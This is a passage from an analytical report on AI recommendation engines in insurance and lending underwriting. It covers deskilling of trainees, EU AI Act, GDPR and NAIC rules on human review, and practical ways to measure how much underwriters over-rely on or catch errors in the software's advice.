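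The period was also unusually turbulent. American property and casualty insurers together lost about $22 billion on underwriting in 2023 and made $23 billion in 2024, according to Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability* (2026). An insurer that raised its prices a year before its competitors, or had fewer customers in the path of storms, could have done much better than average with ordinary software. At AIG, catastrophes and revised estimates for older claims accounted for most of a recent improvement. Its combined ratio was 8.5 points lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but only 1.2 points lower with those two factors excluded.

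Higher profits may also lead insurers to use more analytics, because a profitable insurer can more easily afford a team of data scientists. The dates are another weakness, because WTW published the survey in March 2026 but compares profits from 2022 to 2024. If it classified insurers by the analytics they used at the time of the survey, some Leaders earned part of those profits before they had the tools.

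WTW sells consulting and technology to insurers, so it has an interest in concluding that analytics is profitable. Some of the gap may well be real, since software in the car-loan experiment could pick and price loans better than underwriters did. But the survey can't show how much of the gap is real. The evidence would be more convincing if WTW followed the same insurers before and after they introduced a tool, and compared each line of business separately.

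### How juniors learn, and what automation removes

A tool that improves decisions now could still leave an insurer with less skilled underwriters in ten years. AM Best suggests in its account of the survey that insurers may automate simple risks or review them more lightly, while underwriters concentrate on complex ones. That is a sensible use of experienced staff, but trainees have traditionally learned on the simple files.

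Suppose a trainee handles 1,000 small property submissions in her first year, and 50 of them have something unusual, such as original wiring in a renovated building. She finds 30 of the 50. A senior underwriter who reviews her work finds the other 20 and explains what she missed. She learns what normal looks like from the 950 ordinary submissions, and the 20 corrections show her where she goes wrong.

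Suppose a junior underwriter has 1,000 files, 50 of them unusual. If software clears 800 of the ordinary files and flags 40 of the unusual ones, she reviews the remaining 200 and has to find the other ten unusual files on her own. If the senior underwriter relies on the same flags, he may not notice when she misses them.

A trainee underwriter could still learn faster than before if her employer makes good use of the time the software saves. She might learn more from discussing 200 files with an expert than from rushing through 1,000. The software could also hide its flags until she has written down her own view. This kind of teaching matters more in insurance than in lending, because claims come too late and too rarely to show a trainee her mistakes.

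Some trainees won't miss the practice. Larzelere began his thesis after a young trainee told him he liked having the machine make the decision. Most of the experienced underwriters in the survey worked as before, but a sizable minority spent less time underwriting because they knew the model's decision would stand anyway. If that is common, skills could fade even where a person officially handles every file.

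### The 44% and the 8%

In the hyperexponential survey, 44% of respondents named losing senior staff's judgment before it is passed on as one of their three main concerns. This was the most common answer, followed by AI making decisions too early, to the detriment of craft, at 40%. Only 5% now call the complete replacement of underwriters an urgent issue, down from 18% in 2024.

The 44% suggests that insurers can't count indefinitely on their current experts to catch the software's mistakes. It doesn't show that software is eroding skill, because senior underwriters would retire without AI too. Only 15% of respondents said their firm had found a way to capture what its best underwriters know. In the United States, 37% said this judgment is mostly in people's heads, compared with 26% in Britain.

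Coaching and knowledge transfer came last of ten areas of planned investment, with 8%. This must be the share of respondents who said their organisation was investing in coaching, although the press release describes it as 8% of firms' investment. The figures can't be shares of investment because Rosanes gives 52% for workflow automation and 48% for handling incoming submissions, which add up to 100% without the other eight areas.

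Even so, the figure probably understates how much coaching goes on. The press release refers to coaching "technology", and the question was about investment over the next 12 to 18 months, so an insurer that sits every trainee next to an experienced underwriter but buys no technology might not count. Respondents value coaching by people, since 53% wanted AI kept out of coaching juniors or available only on request. All of them were senior, though, and juniors might have answered differently.

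### Measured loss of skill among doctors

None of these surveys tested whether underwriters get worse at the job. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without the software.

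The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points is probably not due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the two groups of patients were equally healthy, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

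That assumption is very uncertain, because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI arrived. The centres were also busier afterwards, carrying out 1,382 of the study's examinations, with or without AI, compared with 795 before. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths regardless of the software they have.

With AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Loss of skill alone can't easily explain this, since the software was there to help. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or something else about the work had changed.

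Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. She may instead have become less watchful on days without the software because she had got used to its prompts. This would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than lost skill. Similarly, an underwriter who has stopped looking for dangerous wiring may only need a reminder and enough time, while one who never learned to recognise it needs training.

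The study is therefore a reason to test for the problem, but a poor guide to its size. Looking for growths on a screen is similar to looking for red flags in a submission, but it is little like negotiating terms or judging a broker's explanation. The study also does not cover trainees, who may be at greater risk because they have not formed habits of working without AI.

An insurer would most need those skills if its model failed. Lenders' models failed in the pandemic, and they couldn't hire underwriters fast enough to take back much of the work. Keeping up some manual practice need not take much time. If a routine file takes 90 minutes longer by hand than with software, as in Roy and Singh's test, having trainees do 500 files a year by hand would take an extra 750 hours, somewhat less than half of one person's working year. A senior underwriter would also need time to go through the files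 with them.

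## Legal requirements for human review and ways to measure reliance

The law requires some lenders and insurers to keep a person involved in their decisions. The rules are fairly detailed about the authority and training the reviewer needs, but they set no standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch, so a firm that wants to know how many its reviewers do catch has to measure it.

### The EU AI Act

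The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement applies particularly to systems that give people recommendations, as is usual in underwriting.

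The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the separate duties of firms that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell applicants that the firm is using a high-risk system. They must also keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A life insurer should keep them much longer, since a claim may arrive 30 years after the underwriter's decision. Banks and insurers can meet their duty to monitor the system by following existing governance rules for financial firms.

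Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough. They argue that the Act concentrates on the companies that build AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. This seems right, because an underwriter who knows about automation bias may still have only five minutes to review a 60-page submission.

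These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for credit assessment and the other uses on the same list to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Even after the new date, systems that financial firms already use will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so some old credit-scoring systems could stay exempt for years.

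### Which underwriting decisions the Act covers

The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the limits of these categories, though the final version could differ.

In lending, the draft covers credit scores for consumer loans and mortgages. It leaves out systems that only value the property behind a mortgage, detect fraud or set the price of credit. But a system that both assesses the borrower and sets the interest rate counts as high-risk.

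The draft excludes car, home and most other non-life insurance from the high-risk rules, but includes accident and sickness insurance because these policies usually pay for medical treatment. Insurers can therefore use a recommendation engine without meeting the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 when they underwrite the apartment building with the original wiring, a company's general liability policy or a contractor's cover for a construction project.

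Policies that employers buy for their staff are harder to classify. On its *Essential Services* page, the European Commission counts software as high-risk if it predicts a risk group's medical costs and uses them to set a premium for the group's members. This suggests that software for pricing some group health policies is high-risk even though a company is the customer, but the example doesn't mention employers.

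The draft treats ranking as part of the decision in several other fields. It classes a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override the order, because the ranking affects whom they consider. For life and health insurance, the draft covers every step that leads to a policy or a refusal, so software that sorts life insurance applicants by risk would probably fall under the Act. A commercial property insurer can rank submissions the same way without falling under the Act.

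The draft also exempts some software that only prepares material for a person. In public healthcare, for example, a tool that summarises medical reports is exempt from the high-risk duties because the case handler must still review the relevant information before deciding. If regulators applied the same reasoning to life insurance, the exemption would depend on underwriters reviewing the original reports, even though insurers would buy the tool mainly to spare them that work.

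### Credit scores under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

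A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the GDPR, an applicant can therefore often get a human reviewer on request after the software has decided, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight during the system's use.

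Lenders could once easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and some general information, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

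The ruling makes reliance a legal question as well as a practical one. If a lender's staff approve only 1 in 1,000 applicants with poor scores, the lender will find it hard to argue that the score was just one consideration among many. But the Court set no percentage, and staff who read every file carefully could still agree with an accurate score most of the time. To show that its staff work this way, a lender would need evidence of how they reach their decisions.

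Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals. If a company owns an apartment building, neither this article nor the AI Act's high-risk rules cover the insurer's decision. If a landlord owns the building in her own name and the insurer uses software to reject her application without any human involvement, Article 22 may apply.

### Guidance for other kinds of insurance

Insurance law still applies to commercial policies. In its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, explained to national supervisors how existing rules apply to AI. The law firm William Fry notes in *Integrating AI Systems* that the opinion covers insurance AI that falls outside the AI Act's prohibited practices. ICISA, the trade body for credit insurance and surety, advises its members in *Understanding the Implications of Europe’s Latest AI Regulatory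 Guidance* to read the opinion carefully because supervisors are likely to follow it.

EIOPA expects insurers to consider human oversight along with record-keeping, data quality and explainability, in proportion to the risk. According to Mondaq, EIOPA suggested in its draft that human oversight could compensate when an insurer can't fully explain a system's output. This is doubtful, because reviewers may be least able to help when they don't know the reasons for a score. In a field experiment with lenders, evaluators made better decisions about when to override the algorithm if they could see its reasons.

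American states regulate insurance themselves and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and roughly half the states have since issued it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI and confirms that existing insurance law covers decisions made with AI. The NAIC holds that this law applies whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*.

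The bulletin lets insurers match their controls to the risk, and one of the factors is how much humans are involved in the final decision. This is reasonable if the humans actually check the software's recommendations. But an insurer could also cite a reviewer who approves everything to justify weaker testing of its software.

The NAIC has since drafted questions that examiners can use to assess an insurer's human review. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a version that the working group planned to present for adoption in mid-November 2026. That version asks examiners to consider whether the reviewer can really reverse or escalate a decision, whether the reviewer is qualified to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that review works, for example through override and escalation rates. Examiners can also ask for documents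 instead of relying on the insurer's description.

Regulators in 12 states tested the supplement with property and casualty insurers as well as life and health insurers, so it may apply to commercial underwriting. However, many of its questions concern effects on consumers, and examiners can choose which parts to use. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* notes that the supplement is neither a certification nor a new law.

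Version 7.0 also lets regulators skip simple statistical models and fixed rules, because insurers already submit these for review with their rates. That review may show that a score is sound, but not whether underwriters use it well, so regulators have good reason to ask about human review even when the model is familiar.

For lenders, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released its own framework for examining AI use in September 2026, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). It gives examiners standard questions, lists of documents to request and a guide to identifying high-risk uses of AI.

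### Can regulators prevent reviews in name only?

A required reviewer may give the insurer someone to hold responsible without catching many errors. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human reviews it. If he is right, a poor reviewer could be worse than none, because managers and regulators would rely on her and relax other checks.

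The usual reply is that the law can require more than a reviewer's signature. Regulators can check whether reviewers have real authority, enough time and relevant skill. Some firms would fail such an inspection today. The IAPP reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart.

An examiner could check authority by asking for records of overrides that managers let stand and those they reversed. To check time, the examiner could divide an underwriter's working hours by the number of files approved. An underwriter who approves 100 files in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each, which isn't enough to read many inspection reports. To check skill, the examiner could ask the underwriter to explain what goes into a score and when it is likely to be wrong.

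These checks are worth having because they would identify underwriters who have no chance of catching errors, but they can't show that qualified underwriters do catch them. The experienced loan specialists were free to disagree with the model and still did worse than it would have done alone. The objection is therefore a strong reason to test the results of human review, but not a reason to stop requiring it.

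### Comparing decisions with and without advice

An insurer can start by having underwriters record a decision before they see the engine's recommendation. Suppose an underwriter does this for 200 files and disagrees with the engine on 60. Senior colleagues review those 60 without knowing which answer was whose, and find that the engine was right on 40 and the underwriter on 20. After seeing the recommendations, she switches to the engine's answer on 25 of the 40 and 8 of the 20.

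She therefore over-relied on the engine 8 times and under-relied on it 15 times. She was right on 37 of the 60 files, compared with 20 if she had ignored the engine and 40 if she had always followed it. An ordinary log would record only that she overrode the engine on 27 files, or 13.5% of all 200 files.

This method is slow because the underwriter has to work through each file without help. If that takes 90 minutes longer than reviewing a draft, 200 files take an extra 300 hours. Deciding first may also make some people stick to their answers, although it had no clear effect on the loan specialists. The method's main weakness is that it misses inattention. An underwriter who has just read the whole submission is well prepared to question the engine's draft, but on a normal day she might have accepted it without reading anything.

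Withholding the advice on randomly chosen files avoids this problem, because underwriters can work normally on the rest. The engine should still make recommendations for the chosen files and store them where underwriters can't see them. The insurer can then look at the files where the engine was wrong and compare how often underwriters made mistakes with and without its advice.

Suppose 1,200 files have advice and another 1,200 don't, and the engine is wrong on 72 files in each group:

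| | Mistakes without advice | Mistakes with advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 files where the engine is wrong | 22 | 43 |
| 1,128 files where the engine is right | 86 | 29 |
| All 1,200 files | 108 (9%) | 72 (6%) |

The advice is useful overall, but it also causes underwriters to make about 21 mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. An insurer that looked only at the bottom row would miss these mistakes.

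Each group needs about 1,200 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mistake rate from 9% to 6%. At 90 extra minutes a file, working without advice would add 1,800 hours, or about one person's working year. Senior underwriters would also have to judge all 2,400 files. The comparison could also make the engine look more helpful than it is, because underwriters who usually have advice may be out of practice without it.

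A cheaper option is to have a second underwriter decide some of the same files without seeing the advice or the first decision. Suppose the first underwriter agrees with the engine on 95 of 100 files and the second on 80. The gap of 15 files is a rough estimate of how much seeing the advice increases agreement with the engine. A senior colleague can then examine only the files on which the two underwriters differ.

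At two hours a file, the second set of decisions takes 200 hours. The second underwriter is blind only if the system hides the score, the queue position and any suggested terms. She lacks whatever the first underwriter learned from the broker by phone, so some differences between their decisions will come from that information rather than from reliance on the AI. If both use data that the software extracted wrongly, they may make the same mistake, and the comparison would miss it. Even without AI, underwriters set such different premiums that the insurer would need to average over many files before drawing conclusions about price.

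### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct way to test whether underwriters catch errors in AI recommendations is to insert some deliberately. An insurer could alter the recommendation on a real file, wait for the underwriter's decision, and then correct the error before a quote goes out. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the insurer plants 40 errors over several months and an underwriter catches 24, or 60%. Her true catch rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so the test is too small to rank individual underwriters, but it is still useful for the team as a whole. If the engine is wrong on 24 of every 1,000 files and the team catches 60% of its errors, about 10 wrong recommendations get through.

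The insurer also has to count how often the reviewer objects to recommendations that are correct. People in the emissions experiment caught most typing mistakes, so a test made up mostly of those would make reviewers look better than they are. The test should also include cases like the daycare that triggers a special rule.

Someone senior has to invent plausible errors for the test and make sure none reaches a customer. At two hours each, 40 errors would take 80 hours. The test can only include errors its designer thought of, and the engine may make stranger ones.

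If one file in five contains a planted error, underwriters will soon notice and become more careful than usual. One in every 50 would be closer to normal, but an underwriter who handles 50 files a week would then need 40 weeks to see all 40 planted errors. Insurers should tell staff that these tests take place, but not when, and it would be sensible not to count the results towards bonuses at first. Otherwise underwriters will concentrate on finding planted files.

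### Comparing claims on followed and overridden advice

The insurer can easily compare claims because it already has the records. But the files where underwriters overrode the AI are probably unusual, so a simple comparison of loss ratios could mislead.

It helps to compare each group's claims with the engine's predictions for that group. Suppose underwriters accept 300 risks that the engine recommended declining. The engine predicted serious claims on 10% of them, or 30 policies, but only 15 have one. Luck alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so the underwriters probably chose well. They may also have prevented some claims by requiring new wiring, which would be a good result but wouldn't prove that the engine's predictions were wrong for the original buildings.

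If the insurer assigns files at random, it can also compare strict underwriters with lenient ones. Suppose each group receives 1,000 similar files. The strict underwriters accept 700, which lead to 35 serious claims, while the lenient ones accept 760, which lead to 44. The 60 extra policies account for nine extra claims, a rate of 15%, compared with 5% for the strict group. This suggests that the lenient underwriters are overriding the engine too often. The comparison assumes that both groups offer the same terms and that the lenient group accepts everything the strict one would. With so few claims, chance could explain the difference, so the insurer would need many more files.

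Neither comparison covers the applications that underwriters declined, and in liability insurance the claims may take years to arrive. An insurer should therefore keep both the recommendation and the final decision with the policy record until most claims have arrived.

### Reading a sample of low-ranked submissions

All of these methods start with files that somebody opens, so errors in ranking need a separate check.

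Suppose software ranks 7,000 submissions too low for anyone to read. The insurer picks 200 of them at random, and an underwriter finds that 12 deserved a quote. At that 6% rate, the insurer probably missed about 420 good submissions among the 7,000.

The sample could have contained more good submissions than average, or fewer, by chance. The standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

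The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of 6%, from 2.7% to 9.3%, so the true number missed is roughly 190 to 650. This formula is a little crude with only 12 good files in the sample, and a method better suited to small counts gives about 240 to 710. Reading 800 files instead of 200 would halve the width of the range, which would run from about 300 to 540 if the share was still 6%.

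The insurer shouldn't necessarily read all 7,000 submissions. At $100 a file, that would cost $700,000. If a fifth of the insurer's quotes become policies and each policy earns $1,000, the 420 missed submissions would have brought in $84,000 from 84 policies. The sample costs $20,000 and is mainly useful for improving the ranking. If 8 of the 12 good submissions are old apartment buildings with new wiring, the software is probably giving too much weight to age.

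The sample has to be random. Files just below the cut-off probably contain more good risks than the rest, so sampling only those would lead the insurer to overestimate how many it had missed. The underwriter shouldn't know how the software ranked the files, because a low rank could make her dismiss a good risk. The insurer could hide the ranking by removing the scores and mixing the 200 files with others from the top of the queue.

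Even then, the count of 12 depends on one person's judgment, and a colleague might have chosen 8 or 18. A second blind reading would show how much the two readers' counts differ. The insurer should also read the sample soon enough to quote the good submissions. Those quotes would recover some of the cost, and the resulting policies would eventually provide claims data on risks that the software ranked too low.
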